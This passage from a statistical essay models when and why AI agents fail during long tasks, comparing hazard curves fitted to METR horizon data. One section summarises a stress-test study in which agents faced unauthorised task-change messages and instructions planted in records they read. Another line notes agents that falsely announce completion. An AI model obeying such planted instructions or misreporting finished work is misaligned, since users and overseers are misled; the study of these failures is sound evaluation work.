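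Ranaldi and colleagues also inspected 400 failed runs by hand and sorted them into six patterns. The most common, at 25%, was editing a file that resembled the right one, followed by rereading the same files without acting, at 19%. These patterns explain more about the failures than the five labels do, but like the labels, they don't show whether steps or elapsed time caused a failure. An agent might reread a file because it is confused after many steps or because a long pause has removed its earlier notes from the context.

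The reasons agents give for their behavior can be even more misleading. In the 20-step experiment of *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, agents failed by claiming a small reward instead of waiting for a larger one. Gemini 3.0 Flash sorted their stated reasons into seven categories. Fatigue, which included boredom and accumulated effort, accounted for 10.6% of failures overall but 19.7% of those in the last six steps. The higher share in later steps does not show that elapsed time caused these failures, because the agents only wrote about being tired and the experiment did not vary elapsed time separately from steps. The paper also blurs steps with time by calling the first six steps the "first minutes".

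Two researchers checked 200 of these labels and agreed well with the model (Cohen's kappa was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). This means that people and the model read the text in much the same way, but the reason stated in the text may not have been the real cause.

Labeling errors also bias the estimates, and more runs make the estimates more precise without removing the bias. Suppose annotators label a quarter of the 80 time-driven failures in the opening example as step-driven because the visible symptom is a wrong output. The counts become 60 and 60, and a minute seems to carry as much risk as one step, when it actually carries as much as two.

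Running agents at a second pace can expose the labeling error. If the true step risk is the same at both paces, as it is here, the two estimates should be about equal. With the same labeling error and the same number of minutes, however, runs at three steps a minute would give a step risk of about 0.0047, while the slow runs give 0.006.

An annotator who cannot tell what caused a failure can record a set of candidate causes instead of guessing. Engineers call such causes masked. maskedhaz's *Mixed-Distribution Series Systems*, a guide to a statistics package, simulates 500 medical devices, each with four parts that can fail. Each diagnosis includes the part that failed and has a 30% chance of including each of the others. The model's estimates of all seven hazard parameters were within about two and a half standard errors of the true values. But the extra candidates in the simulation were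 random, whereas annotators of agent runs would probably find some causes, such as stale information, harder to recognize than others, such as an expired login.

The guide adds that causes are easier to separate when their hazards have different shapes. For example, a battery that wears out and a circuit that fails at random produce different patterns of failure over time. This could help with agents if an analyst already knew, say, that the step-driven hazard rises and the time-driven one is constant. But when agents run at a fixed pace, a rising hazard fits either clock equally well, so the analyst would need other evidence of which hazard rises.

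Another method uses a comparison group instead of labels. People treated for Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, have more heart and circulatory disease than others, but doctors cannot tell which patients would have become ill anyway. *A multi-state model incorporating estimation of excess hazards and multiple time scales* (Weibull, Lambert and colleagues, 2020) estimates the rate of disease expected for people of the same age and sex in the same year, and attributes the excess to the cancer and its treatment. For agents, the comparison group would be runs with the same tasks and steps but no waiting, and the extra failures in runs with waiting would count as time-driven. The accuracy of this estimate would depend on how closely the two groups matched in other respects.

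### Completions, caps and timeouts

Many runs end because the agent finishes the task. Treating a correct completion as censoring is reasonable when estimating the failure hazard, but a forecast has to treat it as a competing event because a finished run can no longer fail. Suppose each step also has a 2% chance of completing the task, and the other risks stay the same. After an hour, the runs would be divided as follows.

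| Pace | Failed from steps | Failed from time | Completed | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step a minute | 11% | 21% | 53% | 15% |
| 3 steps a minute | 15% | 10% | 74% | 1% |

A Kaplan–Meier curve that censored the completed runs would predict that 51% of the slow runs fail within the hour, but only 32% do. When runs can end in completion, a faster pace cuts time-driven failures by more than half, because agents finish sooner and spend less time exposed to the risk. An agent that wrongly announces it has finished has failed, and the mistake that caused the failure usually came before the announcement.

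Other runs end because they reach a limit. Bouke points out that if the designers fix the limit in advance, the analyst can treat these runs as censored and still estimate cumulative incidence correctly up to the limit. Estimates beyond it need further assumptions.

But a limit fixed on one clock falls at different points on the other, depending on the agent's pace. A cap of 60 steps stops an agent working at one step a minute after an hour, and one working at three steps a minute after 20 minutes. In the original example without completions, 13% of the fast runs would fail from time before reaching this cap, compared with 28% before a 60-minute timeout. The step cap ends fast runs after less elapsed time, and the timeout ends slow runs after fewer steps. If pace is related to difficulty or trouble, the runs removed early differ from those that remain, which biases the estimated hazards.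 The log should therefore record which limit ended each run, along with its step count and elapsed time.

WorldBench shows how hard it can be to interpret a run that reaches a step cap. It stopped runs after 30 steps and labelled 43% of the failures of its weakest model, EuroLLM-9B, as cap hits. That model reached the cap in 58% of its runs and succeeded in only 10.8%, so at least 9% of its runs must have hit the cap, failed and received a different label. Assigning one label per run requires ranking the symptoms, and the ranking affects how common each cause appears.

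Ranaldi and colleagues repeated the benchmark with other caps, which shows what happens to runs with more steps.

| Model | Success with 10 steps | With 30 steps | With 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.4% | 49.2% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4o | 27.3% | 38.6% | 39.5% |
| EuroLLM-9B | 5.2% | 10.8% | 11.9% |

With a cap of 10 steps, many of the stopped runs were healthy, so counting them as failures would be a serious mistake. With a cap of 30, few of the stopped runs had any chance of success, and they mostly spent the extra steps rereading files and making useless edits. Recording these runs as failures at step 30 would create a hazard spike caused by the benchmark's rules. Recording them as censored would imply that they had not failed by step 30, though many had probably gone wrong long before. Checkpoints would avoid both problems.

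WorldBench also stops an agent that repeats the same action five times in a row. This limit depends on how the run is going, so it does not meet Bouke's condition for censoring. Of the 102 evaluations in Bouke's audit, 79 either did not separate runs that exhausted their budget from other failures or did not report whether they had. If a deadline is part of the job itself, as when a customer needs the report within an hour, missing it is a real failure and not censoring.

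### What if one cause were removed?

Suppose a developer can prevent all time-driven failures and wants to know how many runs would still fail. We can model each run as having two hidden failure times. $Y_S$ is when steps would have ended the run if time did no harm, and $Y_T$ is when time would have ended it if steps did no harm. The log records only the earlier of the two and its cause. If the two times are independent, 21% of the slow runs would still fail within an hour even with all time-driven failures prevented.

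Such logs cannot confirm that the two hidden failure times are independent, no matter how many are collected. In *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, Tsiatis (1975) proved that any observed pattern of failure times and causes can be reproduced exactly by a pair of independent hidden times. The proof constructs this pair by using the observed cause-specific hazards as the hazards of the two times. Infinitely many dependent pairs also fit, so a perfect fit from the independent model is not evidence that the times are independent. Statisticians usually also credit David Cox with the result.

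Tsiatis gives an example in which the probability that both hidden times exceed $t_1$ and $t_2$ is

$$\exp(-0.1\,t_1 - 0.2\,t_2 - 0.02\,t_1 t_2).$$

If the second cause were removed, 37% of subjects would survive the first cause until time 10. An analyst who assumed independence would calculate 14%, because the observed hazard of the first cause is $0.1 + 0.02t$ rather than 0.1. The theorem does not affect the cause-specific hazards, so the risks of 0.004 and 0.008 still describe the runs that took place, but they may not show what would happen if one cause were removed.

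Even with no assumption about dependence, the data limit the possible answers. At least 17% of the slow runs would still fail within the hour, because those runs already fail from steps. At most 51% would fail, if every run now lost to time were about to fail from steps anyway. More runs would make both bounds more precise but would not narrow the range between them. *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, by Bedford and Meilijson, discusses bounds of this kind for a machine with two modes of failure.

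Covariates, which are measured characteristics that affect the hazards, can sometimes make the joint distribution identifiable. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) established conditions for this in two common families of models, proportional hazards and accelerated failure time. For agents, pace is a natural covariate. When agents take very few steps an hour, almost all early failures are time-driven, so the distribution of $Y_T$ can be observed. But the result depends on the assumed form of the model and requires a wide range of paces, which ordinary benchmark runs seldom provide.

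The most direct answer is to remove one cause and see what happens. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, used this approach with four kinds of trouble, which they call hazards in the everyday sense of dangers:

- a message in which someone without the authority to do so asks the agent to change the task;
- an instruction planted in a record the agent reads;
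- a request to make changes in an app that the task does not involve;
- an error that does not say whether the agent's last change went through.

One study ran 16 models on 618 tasks with no hazards, with each hazard alone, and with all the hazards together. Average success fell from 69.5% with no hazards to 31.3% with all of them, a loss of 38.2 percentage points. The losses from the single hazards add up to 67.3 points. Some overlap is normal in competing risks, because a run that has already failed from one hazard cannot fail again from another. But if the hazards had acted independently, average success would have been about 21%, so they overlapped more than independent hazards would.

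Some results do not fit any model with fixed hidden failure times. In such a model, adding a cause cannot delay the first failure, so it cannot raise the success rate. But Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 45.6% of runs with the unauthorized message alone and 56.0% with all the hazards present. Claude Opus 5's success rate rose from 35.4% to 45.8%. The other hazards must have changed how these agents responded to the message, perhaps by making them more suspicious.

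Hazards can also combine to cause new failures. Of the failures flagged in runs with all the hazards, 18.9% did not occur in any matching run with a single hazard, and another 21.1% occurred in the matching single-hazard runs for more than one hazard. Lia and Dipta treat the 18.9% as an upper limit on the share caused by interactions. Chance could account for some of it, because the same model can fail in one attempt and succeed in the next. Step limits explain almost none of the extra failures, since fewer than 1% of runs reached the 70-step cap.

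None of these hazards depended on how long the agent waited, so the study provides evidence that causes can interact, but not that steps and elapsed time do. They might interact if, for example, an agent's login expires and it deletes the wrong file during the extra steps it takes to get back in. An annotator would probably label that failure step-driven, even though renewing the login in time would have prevented it.

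## Hazard shapes fitted to agent benchmarks

Most of the hazard shapes published for AI agents come from a single set of runs, METR's, and measure task length by how long the task takes a human. Analysts have fitted a logistic curve, a constant hazard, a Weibull curve and several splines to these runs. The curves are fairly similar for tasks near an agent's 50% horizon but differ for much shorter and much longer ones. None of them uses the number of steps an agent took or how long it ran.

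### From a logistic curve to a constant hazard

Kwa and colleagues adapted their logistic curve from item response theory, a method for scoring exams in which the chance of a right answer depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. They measured difficulty by the logarithm of the time a human takes, and did not set out to model failure during a run. They judged the fit fairly good, apart from a jump in success between tasks under a minute and tasks over a minute. The two groups come from different task suites, and each of the 66 tasks in the shorter group is a single step, so the left end of the curve doesn't describe agents working in a loop.

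Read as a survival curve, METR's first fit already pointed to a falling hazard, although nobody described it that way at the time. The agents' 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons, whereas under a constant hazard they would be only 3.1 times shorter. The observed ratios correspond to a slope $\beta$ between 0.77 and 1, and at those slopes the log-logistic hazard falls throughout.

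*Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* proposed a constant hazard, mainly because a possible mechanism would produce one. As in the $p^N$ law, the agent has to get every part of a long task right, but here the chance of failing a part depends on how long that part takes a human. Dividing an hour's work into six 10-minute parts therefore gives the same chance of success as dividing it into one 20-minute part and forty 1-minute parts. The model also explains why an agent that can do one day's work may not be able to do two. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

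Ord also argued for the exponential on grounds of simplicity, since it has one parameter and METR's curve has two. By eye, the exponential fitted about as well, better for some agents and worse for others. Ord had not run a formal comparison and called for one.

The subtask mechanism ties failure more to steps than to elapsed time, though a fit in human time can't confirm the mechanism. The constant hazard also doesn't imply that agents recover poorly from mistakes, although Ord took it as a hint that they do. In the three-state model of recovery described earlier, the hazard settles at a constant level even when agents fix most of their errors.

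People's success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded on about 50% of tasks lasting an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve combines people of different abilities. A mix of easy and hard tasks could also make agents' success rates fall more slowly than a constant hazard predicts.

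### The Weibull fits

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's runs. The shape parameter $k$ was below 1 for every model, between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the result in February in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. Ord was persuaded because $k$ was significantly below 1 for every model. He did not treat the better fit as decisive, because a Weibull curve includes the exponential as a special case and so always fits at least as well.

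I would expect some of that agreement anyway, since the models all attempted the same tasks.

 

Kwa and colleagues found that models tended to complete the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between models. Any peculiarity of the tasks would therefore push every model's $k$ in the same direction, so a dozen values of $k$ below 1 are far from independent.

Ord estimates the agents' $k$ at around 0.6, and it changed little as models improved. The improvement came from the scale parameter. If $k$ stays fixed, a better model's curve is an older model's curve stretched along the time axis, so the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate. This matches the original measurements, in which the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days.

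Halving the hazard doubles every horizon only if the hazard is constant, although Ord's first essay equates the two for a curve of any shape. The cumulative hazard of a Weibull curve is $(t/s)^k$, so halving the hazard at every point multiplies each horizon by $2^{1/k}$, or 3.2 when $k$ is 0.6. For the same $k$, doubling the horizons requires cutting the hazard by only 34%.

For a given 50% horizon, a lower $k$ means a higher success rate on tasks longer than the horizon and a lower one on shorter tasks. Suppose two workers have a 50% horizon of four hours, one with the human $k$ of 0.37 and the other with a $k$ of 0.6. On 16-hour tasks, the first succeeds 31% of the time and the second 20%. On 15-minute tasks, the first succeeds 78% of the time and the second 88%. Hamilton interprets the low human $k$ to mean that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes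 rarely fail later. He also warns that the two parameters are correlated, that the data are limited, and that human time and difficulty are almost the same thing in these tasks.

### Which curve fits best?

Hamilton compared the Weibull and logistic curves with the Bayesian information criterion, which scores fit and penalizes extra parameters. Both curves have two parameters, so the penalty is the same for each. The Weibull fit better for seven models and the logistic for seven, and a combined analysis of all the models slightly favored the logistic. At the fitted values, the hazard falls under either curve, but the curves differ in how steeply it falls near the start.

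In a March 2026 METR research note, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, Alexander Barry tested eleven alternatives to the standard logistic curve. For each agent and each family of similar tasks, Barry fitted each curve without that family, then checked how well it predicted the agent's results on the family left out. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all agents did best on both measures of error. The Weibull, the standard logistic and a local regression that assumes no formula had similar errors.

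The slope and the apparent shape of the hazard depend heavily on a few failures on easy tasks. A steep logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there flatten the fit. When Barry changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

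METR had also been flattening the curves by mistake. Until March 3, its procedure included a penalty on steep slopes, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered 80% horizons in general. The penalty may partly explain a discrepancy that Ord had pointed out a month earlier. Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but an average 80% one, so Ord expected a low, human-like $k$, but Hamilton's estimate was in the usual range for agents. Ord suspected that the discrepancy was due to noise.

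Errors in the human times flatten the curve too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. Barry estimated the effect of these errors by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizons changed and extrapolating back to no noise. For Opus 4.6 with a Weibull curve, the correction lowered the 50% horizon by 39%, to 6 hours 49 minutes, and raised the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 14 minutes. The ratio of the two horizons determines $k$, which is about 0.50 before the correction and 0.66 after it. Mismeasured task lengths may therefore account for a fair part of the apparent fall in the hazard, though Barry stresses that the extrapolation is very uncertain.

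Nguyen and Fithian fitted one flexible curve to all the agents. Their two models beat the shared-slope logistic on all 12 cross-validated scores, with most of the gain among agents whose horizons lie between 2 and 15 minutes. They found a nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. If success barely changes over that range, the hazard is close to zero there and rises again afterwards. Neither a Weibull nor a log-logistic hazard can fall and then rise, so a single $k$ averages over this shape.

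They also found that repeated runs of the same task provide less information than their number suggests. If runs were independent and succeeded at the rate fitted for the task's length, an agent's attempts at a task would all have had the same result in about 60% of cases, but they did in 83%. An agent mostly either can or can't do a particular task, and the task's length only partly explains which.

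### The 99% horizon

The choice of curve makes the most difference at high reliability. Writing the Weibull curve in terms of its 50% horizon gives $S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}$, and setting this to 0.99 gives

$$T_{99} = T_{50}\left(\frac{\ln(1/0.99)}{\ln 2}\right)^{1/k} \approx T_{50} \times 0.0145^{1/k}.$$

If the 50% horizon is four hours, the 99% horizon is 3.5 minutes under a constant hazard ($k = 1$) and 12 seconds with $k = 0.6$.

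For the log-logistic curve, success at 99% means odds of 99 to 1, so

$$T_{99} = T_{50} \times 99^{-1/\beta}.$$

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which determines the slope $\beta$. At 80%, the odds of success are 4 to 1, so $4^{1/\beta} = 5$ and $\beta = \ln 4/\ln 5$, or 0.86. The 99% horizon is then 69 seconds.

| Curve with a 50% horizon of 4 hours | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 16-hour tasks |
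|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 77 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, $k = 0.9$ | 68 minutes | 2.2 minutes | 9% |
| Weibull, $k = 0.7$ | 48 minutes | 35 seconds | 16% |
| Weibull, $k = 0.6$ | 36 minutes | 12 seconds | 20% |
| Log-logistic, $\beta = 0.86$ | 48 minutes | 69 seconds | 23% |

Ord reports a larger gap, with the Weibull's 99% horizon a twentieth of the log-logistic's. The gap depends on which $k$ is paired with which slope. A $k$ of 0.56 and a slope of 1 would give Ord's factor of 20, while the table's $k$ of 0.6 and slope of 0.86 give a factor of about 6. When both curves have the same 80% horizon, as in the third and fifth rows, they differ only by a factor of 2. Much of the gap therefore comes from the shape parameter, which Barry's corrections change considerably, and less comes from the choice between the two formulas.

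The curve fitted to human results has a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours and $k = 0.37$, which implies a 99% horizon of 0.06 seconds, shorter than any task. But the same curve predicts 95% success on 5-second tasks, which matches the 95% success rate people achieved on tasks lasting 1 to 30 seconds (236 of 249 attempts). People may never reach 99% on tests like these, because they sometimes misread a question or click the wrong option however short the task is.

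In one variant, Barry allowed for this kind of slip by capping success at 99.5%, loosely based on research estimates that people fail trivial tasks between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 times. Adding that cap to the log-logistic example cuts the 99% horizon from 69 seconds to 31 and leaves no 99.9% horizon, since success can't exceed 99.5%.

More data could in principle distinguish these hazard shapes. On 69-second tasks, the constant hazard predicts 0.3% failure, the log-logistic 1% and the Weibull with $k = 0.6$ about 2.8%. Telling 1% from 2.8% with 80% power would take roughly 350 independent tasks of that length, but METR's suite has only 228 tasks of all lengths. METR gives similar reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon, and adds that a few broken tasks could distort it. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds its mechanism more plausible, but he regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain.

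### Does doubling a task quadruple its failures?

A much simpler rule circulates among people who build agents. Brsrk's *Why Your AI Agent Loses the Plot* credits METR with finding that doubling a task's duration "roughly quadruples failure rate". Daily AI Bites' *Why Your AI Agents Keep Failing* repeats the rule without a source. Brsrk lists METR's paper as a reference but doesn't cite a specific passage, and the rule appears to have no primary source.

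It also conflicts with METR's results. For small probabilities, the failure rate of a Weibull curve is about $(t/s)^k$, so doubling the duration multiplies it by $2^k$. Quadrupling requires $k = 2$, which means a steeply rising hazard, but every fit to METR's data has $k$ below 1. The table shows how doubling the duration changes the failure rate under each curve.

| Curve | From 1% failure | From 10% failure | From 50% failure |
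|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, $k = 0.6$ | 1.5% | 15% | 65% |
| Log-logistic, $\beta = 0.86$ | 1.8% | 17% | 64% |
| Constant hazard | 2.0% | 19% | 75% |
| Weibull, $k = 2$ | 3.9% | 34% | 94% |

The rule that doubling human time quadruples the failure rate cannot hold for failure rates above 25%, because the result would exceed 100%. It also doesn't match the measured horizons, where failure rose from 20% to 50% over a roughly fivefold increase in human time. The rule predicts that failure would have reached 80% after a single doubling.

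The example in Daily AI Bites doesn't follow the rule either. In it, a hypothetical agent succeeds at 95% of 1-minute tasks and 60% of 35-minute tasks. Its probability of failure rises eightfold over about five doublings of task length, or by a factor of 1.5 per doubling. A Weibull curve through those two points has a $k$ of 0.65, close to Ord's figure. The rule may be a garbled version of Ord's observation that, under a constant hazard, doubling the duration squares the probability of success.

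Both articles also describe a sharp decline at around 35 minutes. Daily AI Bites attributes this to 35 minutes of continuous operation, a claim about elapsed time, but cites no measurement. Brsrk places the decline at 30 to 40 minutes of task duration and again credits METR. The horizontal axis of METR's curves is the time a human takes to complete the task, so the curves cannot show that agents deteriorate after half an hour of running.

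### Fits on the step clock

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* estimates the hazard separately at each of its 20 steps, using 84,540 runs by eight models. In 17.6% of the runs the agent gave up waiting and claimed the small reward, and in 6.2% of all runs it did so at the first step. The hazard averaged about 0.7% per step over the other 19 steps, roughly a ninth of its first-step value.

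Kaplan–Meier curves differ considerably between models. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had low, nearly flat hazards, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly in the first few steps. The hazards for Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small peaked early and rose again over the last six steps, a pattern that a Weibull curve could not reproduce. The grouping is somewhat uncertain because Qwen3-235B appears among the flat models in the main text but among the early failures in the appendix.

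Prompting the agent to act as a child rather than an adult multiplied the odds of claiming at each step by 8.65, and prompting it to act as a senior multiplied them by 5.6. Pooling such different runs can make the overall hazard fall as runs continue, even if it is constant within each group.

The results are often given in minutes, but each minute is one step. The program advances a counter by one at each step and tells the agent that another minute of its 20 has passed, regardless of real response times. Because every run has exactly one step per announced minute, no analysis of these runs could show whether late failures depend on the number of decisions or on how long the agent has been told it has waited.

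Other fits on the step clock gave different hazard shapes. The repeated-operation experiments of Hou and colleagues mostly gave a $k$ above 1, Serval's hazard of missing duplicates rose about sixfold during a run, and Mittal fitted a constant rate. Those studies repeated the same kind of operation at every length, whereas METR's short and long tasks involve different work. So a $k$ of 0.6 in human time and a $k$ above 1 in steps can both accurately describe their own data.

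### What the public data record

METR publishes raw data and analysis code for its horizons. The dataset that Nguyen and Fithian fitted has one row per run, with the agent, the task, the run number, the result and the task's human time. They also used each task's family, and they state that they ignore the time agents take. The table below compares the fields used in these fits with those needed to model both step-driven and time-driven failure.

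| Field | METR runs, as fitted | Multi-turn consistency runs | Needed for both clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Success or failure at the end | Step at which the agent claimed | Point of failure |
| Steps | Not used | Every step | Count at the failure |
| Tokens | Not used | Not used | Needed to separate out context length |
| Start time | Not used | Not used | Yes, with a time stamp for each step |
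| Duration | Not used | Announced minutes, equal to steps | Elapsed time at the failure |

Suppose the record of every METR run also included its total steps $N$ and its duration $t$. An analyst could then fit the additive model from earlier to the final results:

$$-\ln \Pr(\text{success}) = aN + bt.$$

The software would return estimates of both risks as long as pace varied between runs. These estimates would mean little because the totals include everything the agent did after its fatal mistake, as do token totals and a pace averaged over the whole run. If failing agents spent an extra hour retrying slow tests, the fit would attribute their failures to elapsed time, even though the failures had caused the extra time.

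METR also gives its agents a token limit and a time limit, and a run's final result doesn't show whether it reached either limit. Run start times could show whether failures cluster after a model update or when servers are busy.

The runs by Khanal and colleagues come closer to providing the data a two-clock model needs, because they have time-stamped logs and scores for subtasks as well as whole tasks. An analyst could use them to place some failures between two subtasks and count the steps and minutes up to that point. But Khanal and colleagues did not randomize the pace of the runs, so even a well-fitting model would not establish what caused the failures.

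## Why a falling hazard can come from mixing easy and hard tasks

Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour of human time, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 1.0. If the mix is the same at every length, an agent's average success rate on tasks of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-0.1t} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-t}.$$

Treated as a single survival curve, this average has a hazard that falls from 0.55 to about 0.16 over three hours, even though each task's hazard stays constant.

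| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Hard tasks' share of successes | Pooled hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0.55 |
| 1 hour | 90% | 37% | 64% | 29% | 0.36 |
| 2 hours | 82% | 14% | 48% | 14% | 0.23 |
| 3 hours | 74% | 5% | 40% | 6% | 0.16 |

At three hours, nearly all the successes come from easy tasks, so the pooled hazard is close to the hazard for easy tasks. A Weibull curve through the average success rates at one and three hours has a shape parameter of 0.65, within the range that Hamilton (2026) found for leading agents.

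The same thing happens with any mix of constant hazards. If $\lambda$ is a task's hazard, the slope of the pooled hazard is

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -\mathrm{Var}(\lambda \mid T > t),$$

so the pooled hazard falls as long as the surviving tasks differ at all.

Demographers worked this out for human deaths. In *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality* (1979), Vaupel, Manton and Stallard developed life tables for populations whose members differ in frailty, an unobserved multiplier on each person's hazard. They found that standard methods, which ignore these differences, underestimate how fast individuals age. Vaupel and Yashin extended the point to animals and machines in *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (1985). The members at highest risk leave first. A policy based on the population-wide pattern can go wrong if its effect depends on how individuals respond.

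A developer deciding whether to split up a long task needs to know how the hazard changes within that task, and the pooled curve doesn't show this. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a particular four-hour task that could be split into four one-hour jobs, each with a fresh start and a perfect handover. If the hazard within the task follows a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6, each fresh start returns the agent to the early period, when the hazard is highest, and the chance of completing all four jobs is 30%. The chance stays at 50% if the hazard is constant and rises to 84% if the shape is 2.

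Ord warned about mixing in a footnote to *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, but did not mention it in the later essay accepting Hamilton's result.

### A lower bound on the shape within a task

Zhao worked out in November 2026 what a horizon curve can reveal about the hazard within a task. METR's log-logistic curve is $S(t) = 1/\{1+(t/h)^\beta\}$, where $h$ is the 50% horizon. For $\beta = 1$, one line shows that constant hazards can produce it. Let the hazards vary between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean $1/h$. The average success rate is then

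$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, h e^{-h\lambda}\, d\lambda = \frac{h}{h+t} = \frac{1}{1+t/h}.$$

Zhao shows that some distribution of constant hazards also produces the log-logistic curve for each $\beta$ below 1. No such distribution exists when $\beta$ is above 1, because the log-logistic hazard then rises at first, and the overall hazard from a mix of constant hazards can only fall or stay level.

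The hazard within a task need not be constant either. In Zhao's frailty model, the chance of completing task $i$ is

$$p_i = \exp\{-Z_i\,(t_i/s)^k\},$$

where $Z_i$ is the task's frailty and $k$ is now the shape within a task. The frailties can have any distribution, as long as it is the same for short and long tasks. Zhao proves that this model can produce a log-logistic curve with slope $\beta$ if and only if $k \ge \beta$. The same holds for a fitted Weibull curve, with its shape in place of $\beta$. Mixing tasks can make a curve flatter but never steeper, so the fitted shape is only a lower bound on $k$.

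Ord's figure therefore means that $k$ is at least about 0.6, so the hazard within every task could be falling, constant or rising. Zhao simulated tasks whose hazards were constant within each task but varied widely between tasks, and a Weibull fit to the results gave a shape of 0.53.

Two published horizons are enough to check whether $k$ must be above 1. If the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, $k$ has to be above 1. If it is a quarter or less, $\beta$ is at most 1. METR's typical ratio is one fifth, which gives the $\beta$ of 0.86 calculated earlier. A $k$ of 0.9 would fit that curve exactly as well as a $k$ of 3, and measuring the curve more precisely would not help to choose between them.

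For some agents, the result of this check depends on which tasks are included. METR has published two overlapping releases of its run data, an older one with 170 tasks and a newer one with 228. Zhao's estimate of $\beta$ for GPT-5 is 1.11 in the older release, which implies a rising hazard within tasks. In the newer release, the estimate is 0.79, which doesn't show whether the hazard rises or falls.

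### How much tasks of the same length differ

Mixing can explain the falling hazard only if tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. To estimate how much they differ, Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, refitted METR's data with an item-response model that gives each task its own difficulty, partly predicted by how long it takes humans. One standard deviation of the difficulty not predicted by human time was equivalent to making the task about 4.7 times longer. A 10-minute task that is one standard deviation harder than average for its length is about as hard for an AI as an average 47-minute task.

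Mixing easy and hard tasks is enough to account for METR's fitted curves, even if the hazard doesn't fall within any task. Suppose each task has a constant hazard, and the hazards follow a lognormal distribution in which one standard deviation is a factor of 4.7. The 80% horizon would then be about 18% of the 50% horizon, close to the one fifth that METR typically finds. If every task had the same hazard, it would be 32%. This comparison is only rough, because Moss's model is not a survival model.

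Moss used the spread in difficulty to distinguish two kinds of 80% horizon. The typical horizon applies to a task of average difficulty for its length, and the marginal horizon applies to a task picked at random. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical horizon of about 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of about 0.8 minutes, while METR had reported 15 minutes. The marginal horizon is shorter because a few very hard tasks lower the average success rate, even among short tasks.

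In replies to the post, METR's Thomas Kwa and Alexander Barry disagreed with Moss's description of METR's figure as a typical horizon, and Moss accepted that the description was wrong. METR's fit pools all tasks of similar length, so the mix of difficulties already flattens its curve. Barry's model gave recent agents 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspected that Moss's estimate of the spread in difficulty was too wide because it counts errors in the human completion times as differences in difficulty. Many tasks have no measured time, including about 25 of the 30 longest. If the true spread is smaller, mixing explains less of the decline.

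### What repeated runs add

METR typically runs each agent eight times on each task, and the agreement between those runs shows how much the tasks differ in difficulty for that agent. Suppose an agent succeeds in half its runs on four-hour tasks. Two runs of the same task will both succeed 50% of the time if the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, but only 25% of the time if it has a 50% chance on every task.

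Zhao turns this into an estimate of $k$. If two runs of a task are independent, the chance that both succeed is

$$p_i^2 = \exp\{-2Z_i\,(t_i/s)^k\} = \exp\{-Z_i\,(2^{1/k}\,t_i/s)^k\}.$$

The right-hand side is the chance of a single success on a task of the same frailty that is $2^{1/k}$ times as long. Averaging over all the frailties gives

$$S_2(t) = S(2^{1/k}\,t),$$

where $S_2$ is the curve for two successes out of two. On an axis that shows $\log_2$ of human time, where each unit is a doubling, $S_2$ is the single-run curve shifted to the left by $1/k$. The frailties drop out of the calculation, so the analyst doesn't need to know their distribution.

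The table shows three values of $k$ that all produce the same single-run curve, with a slope $\beta$ of 0.8 and a 50% horizon of four hours.

| Shape within a task | Shift, in doublings | One run succeeds on a four-hour task | Two runs both succeed | Length at which two runs both succeed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 0.8$, falling hazard | 1.25 | 50% | 33% | 101 minutes |
| $k = 1$, constant hazard | 1 | 50% | 36% | 120 minutes |
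| $k = 2$, rising hazard | 0.5 | 50% | 43% | 170 minutes |

When $k$ is large, success on a task of given difficulty drops sharply around some length. The agent then almost always succeeds or almost always fails on most tasks, so repeated runs of the same task agree closely. The pooled curve can still be shallow if the drop comes at very different lengths for different tasks. Nguyen and Fithian had already found more agreement than independent runs with a common success rate would produce, but they did not use it to study the hazard within a task.

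The estimate needs only the number of successes on each task. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, both runs succeed in 15 of the 28 possible pairs, or 54%. Zhao fits a logistic curve to the single-run results, then finds the shift that best matches the pair results.

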